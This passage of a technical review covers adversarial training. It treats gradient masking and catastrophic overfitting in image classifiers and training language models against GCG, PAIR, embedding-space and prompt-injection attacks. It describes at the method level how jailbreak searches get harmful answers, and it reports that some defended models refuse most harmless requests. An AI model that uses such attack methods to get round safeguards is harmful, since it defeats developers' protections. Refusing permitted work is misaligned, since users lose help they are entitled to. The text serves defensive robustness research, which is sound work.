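| Standard adversarial training | 85.04% | 49.12% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 50.20% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 49.06% | 43.65% |
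| With A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

CAS and CIFS raise accuracy under both PGD and C&W but lower it under AutoAttack. A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD and three under AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. All of these networks are well below that, so they represent a common experimental set-up rather than the state of the art.

The gains from dynamic training in 2019 were the same size as those from CAS and CIFS, and Wang and colleagues published them before AutoAttack existed. A later baseline from Gonçalves and colleagues, a much smaller network trained with plain ten-step PGD, has the same clean accuracy as the dynamically trained WideResNet and slightly higher accuracy under both 20-step PGD and C&W.

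## When the attack fails during training

Parameter updates can lower the training loss without making the network more robust. They can reshape the loss so that the next attack ends at a low-loss point while higher losses remain elsewhere in the ε-ball. In this failure, called gradient masking, the input gradients don't lead attacks to the high-loss points, so the network looks more robust than it is.

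### How one step can miss the maximum

FGSM is especially prone to failure because it relies on a single gradient. Suppose the loss of a two-class network depends on one pixel, which can change by r, with |r| ≤ 0.1. The table compares the loss before training with two possible results of training.

| Stage | Loss | Loss at the FGSM point, r = 0.1 | Highest loss in the ball | FOSC at the FGSM point |
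|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 + 5r | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| After training, flattened | 0.5 + r | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After training, bent | 0.5 + 0.5 sin(10πr) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

With two classes, a loss above ln 2 (0.69) means the model misclassifies the image. Flattening the loss surface removes the adversarial example, while bending it leaves one at r = 0.05. FGSM misses that example because it steps past the peak to a point where the loss is no higher than at the clean image. The bent surface also has a lower training loss than the flat one (0.5 instead of 0.6), so minimising the loss on FGSM examples favours it.

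PGD with steps of 0.025 would reach the peak in two steps. FOSC also detects the failure if the trainer computes it at the FGSM point. The slope there is −15.7 and the pixel can move back by 0.2, so FOSC is 3.1. At the point PGD reaches, FOSC is zero. A trainer therefore has to measure FOSC on the adversarial examples used for training, not on examples from a stronger test attack, to detect this failure.

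### The course of a collapse

The loss of a real network can bend this way within a single epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the result catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with ε = 8/255, had these accuracies against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
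| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step ε | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, since it is over 85% for the two networks with no robustness. Robustness collapses on the training images too, whereas in robust overfitting it declines only on new images. Wong and colleagues could therefore detect the collapse by running PGD on a small batch of training data, and they stopped training when accuracy under that attack dropped.

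*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) follows one such run on CIFAR-10. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM's single step solved the inner maximisation nearly as well as PGD's many steps. Then, within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

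They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the ε-ball. A value of 1 means that the gradient has the same direction throughout the ball, as it does when the loss is linear, so FGSM is exact. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch, after which the gradient at the clean image gave almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the ball.

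Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Images that the network had classified by a small margin lost their robustness first. About 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image.

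A short multi-step attack also failed to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, even as ten-step PGD broke the network. Three such steps from the clean image move a pixel by at most 6/255, so they cannot reach the edge of the ball.

Once FGSM fails, training is close to ordinary training on clean images, which explains the rise in clean accuracy. The examples also no longer lie where the loss is high, so FGSM training seldom restores robustness on its own, but a better attack can. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to PGD for a few batches whenever FGSM training collapsed, and the network regained its robustness each time.

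### Why random starts help

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start works because it produces varied perturbations. FGSM started from the clean image changes each pixel by exactly ε, or not at all where the gradient is zero, so the network never trains on changes of intermediate size.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing every perturbation from ten-step PGD into a corner of the ε-ball. The resulting networks had 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the networks did not need to train on points inside the ball, only on corners with a high loss.

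Their alternative explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. If FGSM starts at a uniformly random point, takes a step of α ≤ 2ε and projects back into the ball, the mean squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

For α = 1.25ε, the square root of this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. A linear approximation is usually more accurate over a shorter distance, so the single step is less likely to overshoot. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should then do about as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step.

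A shorter step only delays the failure. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255, accuracy under PGD was zero. The failure also returns with longer training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Still, single-step training does not always fail. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with FGSM from a random start, then used the solver-based method of Tjeng and colleagues to compute the networks' exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1. It was 96.8%, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

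### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters can collapse. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the collapse to particular filters, so they proposed a penalty on the whole network, GradAlign:

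λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x₀, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x₀ + η, y) ) ],

where η is a random point in the ε-ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bending the loss now has a cost, because it turns the gradient. In the one-pixel example, the gradient is positive at the clean image and negative for r between 0.05 and 0.1, so many random points would incur the maximum penalty of 2λ.

FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any ε up to 16/255, nor in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. It also did not collapse when training ran for 200 epochs. Two-step PGD without the GradAlign penalty collapsed at large ε.

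GradAlign's main drawback is the extra computation. Training took three times as long as with FGSM alone, because the penalty depends on input gradients and each parameter update has to differentiate through them. An FGSM epoch takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs, so GradAlign takes about six times as much as ordinary training, while ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much.

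### Causes proposed in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has looked for warnings and fixes that require less computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) highlights abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the attack than before. A few appear before the collapse. The proposed remedy, AAER, adds a penalty that discourages them.

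Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse partly to the fixed step size. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM at many step sizes and found that it resisted some but was highly vulnerable to others, as in the one-pixel example, where the attack fails with a step of 0.1 but succeeds with a step of 0.05. They call this epsilon overfitting.

Their method adapts the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. Along p, the slope is ‖g‖₁ at the start and ⟨p, g′⟩ at the end. If the slope changes linearly, it reaches zero at a step size of

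α\* = α / (1 − ⟨p, g′⟩/‖g‖₁).

In the one-pixel example the slope goes from 15.7 to −15.7 over a step of 0.1, so α\* = 0.1/2 = 0.05, which is where the peak is. To save time, SORA estimates the ratio from earlier batches, limits α\* to 2ε and gives every pixel a random step between 0 and α\*.

The cosine between g and g′, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, can also be used to detect the failure early. It needs almost no extra computation, because the parameter update already propagates gradients back nearly to the input. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

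A fix tuned on CIFAR-10 can also fail on other datasets. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, AAER had only 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, which uses larger random noise without clipping, had 1.90% and SORA had 35.54%. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, SORA had 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD, so using only this weaker attack would have overstated its robustness by about ten points.

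*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted pattern instead of the image's content. The comparison is plausible because FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label. This would also explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy.

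Pan attributes the failure to the weights. He moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77%. He concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

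Label smoothing may account for part of this flatness. Pan's setting gives the correct class a target probability of about 0.64 instead of 1, so the loss on CIFAR-10 cannot fall below 1.44, while random guessing gives 2.30. Large changes in accuracy therefore produce fairly small relative changes in loss.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. He combined this with a loss that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, though Pan notes that this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%.

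The resets did not fix plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.34%. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in how the weights drift, which eventually pulls the average along. Such a bias suggests that FGSM training pushes the network towards the collapse, rather than the weights drifting there at random.

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack from Pan's comparison, which takes its results for older methods from a benchmark he co-wrote. Each network is the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD, so a network that collapsed late in training does not necessarily score zero.

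| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| AAER | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

The best single-step methods now match multi-step training on these datasets. The low AAER average on Tiny-ImageNet has a standard deviation of 11.65 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead adapts the norm that FGSM uses to shape its step. This method adds only 2% to FGSM's training time and reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10, although that result also relied on a noisy start and a consistency term.

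### Instability in TRADES

Using ten attack steps does not rule out gradient masking. Li and colleagues found it in TRADES, a widely used method that minimises

L(θ, x₀, y) + β · max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x₀) ‖ p(x₀ + r) ).

The first term is the loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) is the list of class probabilities at x, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) measures how far q departs from p. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change and 0.19 if they change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5). The weight β sets the balance between clean accuracy and stability. The attack searches for the largest change in the output, regardless of the correct label.

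Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1. The two runs below differ only in their random seeds.

| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Self-adjusting PGD on cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

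Anyone choosing between these networks by clean accuracy and ten-step PGD would pick the unstable one, even though it is only about half as robust as the other. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers this network's accuracy far more than either form of PGD does. This is strong evidence of gradient masking, because an attack with accurate gradients should normally do better than random search.

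Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. In the default setting, seven of ten seeds were unstable. All ten were unstable with batches of 128, and none were with batches of 512. Lowering β to 1 made every run unstable, but no run was unstable with β = 6 and batches of 256. Instability was rare on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none were at β = 3.

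To find when the masking began, they tracked FOSC and step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), the average cosine between the gradient signs at each pair of attack steps. If no gradient coordinate is zero, the cosine of two sign vectors is 1 − 2f, where f is the share of coordinates whose signs differ. An SGCS of 0.8 therefore means that the signs at two steps differ on a tenth of the pixel values on average. A low value suggests a rugged loss, where the gradient keeps changing direction. SGCS leaves out the gradient at the final point, so only FOSC would detect a reversal there.

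In the unstable run, FOSC began to rise sharply and SGCS changed abruptly at epoch 102. Accuracy under PGD fluctuated only slightly. Around then, accuracy on the perturbed training images caught up with accuracy on the clean ones and sometimes exceeded it, as in catastrophic overfitting. The gradient of the divergence term spiked in several batches of that epoch, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady.

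Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem comes from the attack that maximises the divergence. When they replaced it with ordinary ten-step PGD on cross-entropy, the gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack returned to its normal size, but clean accuracy fell by about three points.

Some unstable runs recovered by themselves. In one, FOSC dropped almost to zero at epoch 142, in the same epoch as a small dip in clean accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch had caused a large parameter update, which moved the network out of the rugged region. They imitated this deliberately:

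1. Measure FOSC on held-out images after every epoch.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.
3. Never select a checkpoint whose FOSC is above the threshold.

With the same seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%. FOSC was a good warning sign here because it jumped above its values in earlier epochs of the same run.

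### Masking that lowers FOSC

A rugged loss has steep slopes in changing directions, so an attack tends to stop where the loss could still rise, and FOSC is high. If the network is instead almost certain of its answer across most of the ball, the loss is saturated and FOSC is close to zero even though the attack has made no progress, as with the rescaled classifier earlier.

Raina and colleagues demonstrated the effect of saturation by dividing the output scores of their ordinarily trained DeBERTa text classifier by a constant T at test time. The model becomes overconfident when T is far below 1 and underconfident when T is far above 1. Its answers stay the same, so clean accuracy remained at 88.96%. The table shows accuracy under three attacks that alter words or letters.

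| Version of the same model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Underconfident | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |

No text became harder to misclassify, and an attacker can undo the effect by rescaling the model's scores. Training can also make a model this overconfident unintentionally, as it did with DDi.

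FOSC does not apply directly to attacks that change words. In an image classifier, underconfidence lowers FOSC, and so does overconfidence at correctly classified points. For example, if a two-class network has a margin of 2, dividing its scores by 1,000 makes the loss gradient, and therefore FOSC, about 240 times smaller.

A network that ignores its input has an FOSC of zero. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues explain in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* how adversarial training can produce such a network. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every image is unaffected by perturbations, so training against an attack tends to favour these dead units. If every unit in a layer dies, the layers before it receive no gradient and the layers after it give a constant output. This usually happens in narrow networks with a large ε.

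A single FOSC value cannot distinguish a robust network from one that masks its gradients. The value can be low because the attack converged well on a robust network, or because the network is saturated or constant. It can be high because the loss surface is rugged, or because an attack on a robust network needed more steps.

### What to log during training

A trainer can distinguish most of these cases by recording a few more numbers on a fixed set of held-out images:

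- FOSC on the examples from the training attack, together with ε‖g‖₁ at the same points.
- The loss after one step of size ε and after a long PGD attack, such as 50 steps.
- The highest loss from one random start and from ten.
- Accuracy under a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, applied to the raw scores because rounded probabilities can hide small changes.

The next table shows the pattern to expect in each case. Most entries follow from the mechanisms above, and few experiments have measured all these quantities together.

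| State of the network | FOSC and gradient norm | One step or many | Restarts | Gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, attack converged | Low FOSC, ordinary norm | Similar losses | Little change | Finds few new errors |
| Robust, attack unfinished | High FOSC that falls with more steps | Many steps somewhat higher | Little change after enough steps | Finds few new errors |
| Catastrophic overfitting | High FOSC at the one-step example | Many steps much higher | Often higher losses | Finds many new errors |
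| Rugged loss | High FOSC, high norm | Both may miss the maximum | Results vary, best loss rises | Can beat PGD |
| Saturated loss | Both near zero | Both near the clean loss | Little change | Finds new errors |
| Constant output | Both zero | Identical losses | No change | Finds nothing, clean accuracy near chance |

If FOSC and the gradient norm are both tiny, rerunning PGD on rescaled scores can reveal that the network is overconfident. For single-step training, checks once per epoch may come too late. In Pan's experiments, the collapse took about 75 batches, and resets worked only if they came promptly. In one run, resetting after a fall of eight points left the network with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten points, the reset came an epoch later and the network finished with 7.94%. PertAlign takes little enough computation to record at every batch.

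A sudden improvement is also suspicious. One of Pan's collapsed networks kept an accuracy of 59.2% under ten-step PGD on held-out images, and its training attack still pointed in nearly the same direction as PGD. On the test set, its accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan thinks the network had memorised the validation data, but it is hard to see how if those images were kept out of training. The network's clean accuracy had also risen to 92.6%, while runs of the same method that didn't collapse stayed near 80%. That rise alone was reason to run a stronger attack.

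## The inner maximisation in adversarial training of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts what comes next. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often find a wording that still gets a harmful answer. Adversarial training counters this much as it does for images. An attack searches for inputs that make the model comply, and the parameter update then trains the model to refuse them.

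The inner maximisation is harder for text than for images because text is discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced by another token. A text therefore has no ε-ball of slightly altered texts around it, the loss has no gradient with respect to the choice of token, and FOSC does not directly apply. Some methods still search over tokens, while others run gradient ascent on the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model.

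Attacks on language models also have a different objective. They usually raise log P(t | x), the log-probability of a chosen harmful response t to the input x, whereas image attacks usually lower the probability of the correct class. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. A lower rate is better, but it may only mean that the attack's search was poor.

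### Search over token sequences

In *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, Mazeika and colleagues introduce a training method called R2D2. Its attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), looks for tokens that make the harmful response most likely when they follow the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and room for 20 of them, there are about 10⁹⁰ possibilities. GCG uses gradients to propose token changes, then runs the model on the candidates to see which works best. One attack on a model with seven billion parameters takes about 20 minutes, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and improves them gradually:

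1. Draw eight requests from the pool.
2. Improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the model to make the harmful responses less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool.

Over 500 updates this comes to 20,000 GCG steps, or about 40 for each of the roughly 500 attacked requests. For comparison, the tests in *MixAT* (2025) run GCG for 500 steps. Even so, GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model on only 5.9% of requests, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the request.

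A token search has reached a local maximum when no change of a single token would raise the objective. Checking this for 20 tokens takes about 640,000 runs of the model, as many as 1,250 GCG steps with 512 candidates each. A gradient can be used to estimate the effect of every replacement far more quickly, but the estimate is linear and can be badly wrong, because replacing a token is a jump to a distant point. Even at the best possible text, the estimate may be that some replacement would raise the objective.

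### Gradient ascent on embeddings

The first layer of a language model turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues perturb these vectors directly. Their attack takes ten gradient steps and can move each token's embedding by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, which they set relative to the average length of an embedding. Their main method, CAT, then updates the model much as R2D2 does. A variant, CAPO, uses a loss that needs no ordinary conversations.

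On 40 HarmBench requests, this training reduced GCG's success rate against Zephyr-7B from 75% to 5%, and PAIR's from 87.5% to 10%. On Mistral-7B, GCG's rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%.

How much computation this saves depends on how one counts. Xhonneux and colleagues count forward and backward passes and estimate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many as CAPO, which works out to about 700 times as many as CAT. They assume 2,000 R2D2 updates with 32 attacked requests each, but *HarmBench* gives 500 updates with eight. With the *HarmBench* figures, the same formula gives R2D2 about 44 times as many passes as CAT. *MixAT* lists 128 GPU hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT, a factor of about ten.

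### Gradient ascent on activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors that later layers compute. Casper and colleagues point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) that embeddings can count as the model's first latent state, so the embedding attack is a special case of a latent attack.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb four layers at once, with a separate Euclidean limit for each layer, and only at the token positions of the request. They perturb later layers because models represent more abstract features there, so one perturbation might stand in for many different attacks. After Llama3-8B was trained on refusals alone, GCG attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time and PAIR attacks 14.3%. Adding perturbations of both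 embeddings and activations lowered these rates to 0.9% and 3.3%. The comparison does not measure the effect of each kind of perturbation separately.

They also compared R2D2 with training on embedding attacks, both on Llama2-7B. R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it trains on (0.7% compared with 1.9%), and worse against PAIR (6.5% compared with 3.0%). The version with activations used about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

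### FOSC for embeddings and activations

Both continuous attacks have a feasible set with a gradient, so FOSC applies to them. For a Euclidean ball the dual norm is again Euclidean, and

FOSC = ε‖g‖₂ − ⟨r, g⟩,

where g is now the gradient of log P(t | x). If every token or layer has its own ball, FOSC is the sum of these expressions. For example, suppose that ε = 0.1 and a request has two tokens. The first has g = (3, 4) and r = (0.06, 0.08), so it contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The second has g = (1, 0) and r = (0, 0.1), so it contributes 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. FOSC is 0.1, and all of it comes from the second token, whose perturbation has full length but the wrong direction.

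The formula shows a flaw in the embedding attack as Xhonneux and colleagues describe it. The attack steps along the sign of the gradient, which suits a limit on each coordinate, but it limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. If the gradient is (7, 1) throughout a ball with ε = 0.1, the sign steps lead to r = (0.071, 0.071), while the best perturbation is (0.099, 0.014). FOSC then stays at 0.14, a fifth of its value at the clean input, however many more steps the attack takes. The fraction is also about a fifth when the gradient has thousands of normally distributed coordinates. Stepping along the gradient itself would avoid this problem.

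Short attacks may also stop well inside the ball. FOSC is then at least (ε − ‖r‖₂)‖g‖₂, because ⟨r, g⟩ is at most ‖r‖₂‖g‖₂. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements LAT with 16 steps, a learning rate of 0.001 and a radius of 6. If these are plain gradient steps from the clean activations, the gradient's norm must average at least 375 for the attack to reach the edge of the ball.

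The objective log P(t | x) avoids the misleadingly low FOSC of an overconfident image classifier. When the model confidently refuses, the harmful response t is very unlikely, but the gradient of its log-probability does not vanish. The gradient vanishes when t is almost certain, and by then the attack has succeeded.

However, FOSC can be low on this objective even when the training loss is far from its maximum. In R2D2 and CAT, part of the loss rewards a fixed refusal, and the attack does not optimise that part. The perturbation that makes the harmful response most likely may not be the one that makes the refusal least likely, so the convergence theorem would not apply even if the loss were smooth and strongly concave.

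Sheshadri and colleagues observed that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they also tried restricting r to an ellipsoid instead of a ball, with r = Au and ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε for a matrix A. FOSC is then ε‖Aᵀg‖₂ − ⟨r, g⟩. When they trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books, it forgot less with the ellipsoid than with the ball, but its general performance suffered less.

### The ball and the texts outside it

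An exact solution in embedding space would still leave the token problem open, because the ball may contain no text except the original. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the smallest distance between any two of the 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, is 0.030 in the maximum norm, 30 times the paper's ε of 0.001. In CAT, ε ranges from 0.05 to 0.3 of the average embedding length, so two embeddings of that length are within ε of each other only if the angle between them is below about 3° at the smallest ε and 17° at the largest. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that mapping perturbed embeddings back to their nearest tokens returned the original tokens.

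Real attacks can add tokens or rewrite the whole request. If the new text has a different length from the original, it lies outside the ball for every ε. The highest log P(t | x) in the ball is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve with text. It may be higher, because no text produces the perturbed embeddings, or lower, because the best text lies outside the ball.

The evidence that embedding attacks help at all is thus empirical. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation rests on four models, all versions of Gemma. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for a simplified model with linear attention, including a bound on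 robustness that depends on the radius in embedding space.

### Combining text and embeddings

*MixAT* centres the perturbation ball on text closer to real attacks. It paraphrases a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and runs the embedding attack around the paraphrase. Half of the training batches use paraphrases and half the original requests. MixAT draws the strategies at random, so it maximises only over the embeddings. FOSC could measure convergence within one ball, but not whether another paraphrase would have given a higher loss.

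The table gives results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded, counting the plain request as an attack. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. One of the two LAT versions preserves ordinary behaviour by penalising changes in the model's outputs, and the other does so by training on ordinary conversations.

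| Training | Estimated cost | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | $192 | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT, retrained | $20 | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT, output penalty | $8 | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| LAT, conversations | $8 | 20.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| MixAT | $11 | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | $80 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

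R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but some other attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests. R2D2 also refused most harmless requests. Like a classifier with constant output, a language model that refuses everything makes the inner problem easy but is useless.

The LAT rows may understate that method's robustness. On Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to the LAT model its developers released, but on 67.5% of requests to the version retrained for *MixAT*. Test attacks also vary between papers. PAIR succeeded against the released R2D2 model on 60% of requests in the table by Xhonneux and colleagues, but on 7.5% in *MixAT*.

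### Varying the strength of the inner attack

A few studies vary how hard the training attack searches. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO using a single attack step of size ε instead of ten steps. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5% with one step and to 17.5% with ten. The difference is four requests out of 40, so it could be chance, but it gives no sign that the longer search helped. Scores on general benchmarks were slightly worse with one step. Training without any attack lowered GCG's rate only to 67.5%, so the perturbations clearly mattered.

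In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) study prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Their training attack searches over readable text and keeps the strongest of up to 240 candidate injections. Compared with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on fixed injections, this adversarial training cut the success rates of three attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5. The full method, which also changes the training loss, did not noticeably reduce performance on nine benchmarks. A stronger search over realistic inputs therefore looks more useful than extra steps in embedding space, though no experiment compares the two using equal compute.

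*MixAT* reports a similar result. Adding GCG examples to a tenth of the training mix, with 100 search steps each, lowered GCG's success rate on Llama3-8B from 22.5% to 2.5%, but training took almost eight times as long. Training on attacks against the original model instead of the current one raised the share of requests on which any attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%.

Robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that rank search results or rate answers. Stronger training with token swaps steadily improved robustness to swaps, but its effect on robustness to inserted text was often weak or mixed, and it sometimes made the models less robust.

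None of these studies reports FOSC or a comparable measure of convergence for its training attacks. *HarmBench* comes closest, with a plot of GCG's loss against the number of steps. GCG could not reach a low loss on the R2D2 model, but the plot cannot show whether a better search would have. Umrajkar uses FOSC to schedule training for CLIP, but the attack perturbs images. Xhonneux and colleagues compared one attack step with ten, and measuring FOSC could have shown whether the longer attack came closer to a maximum.
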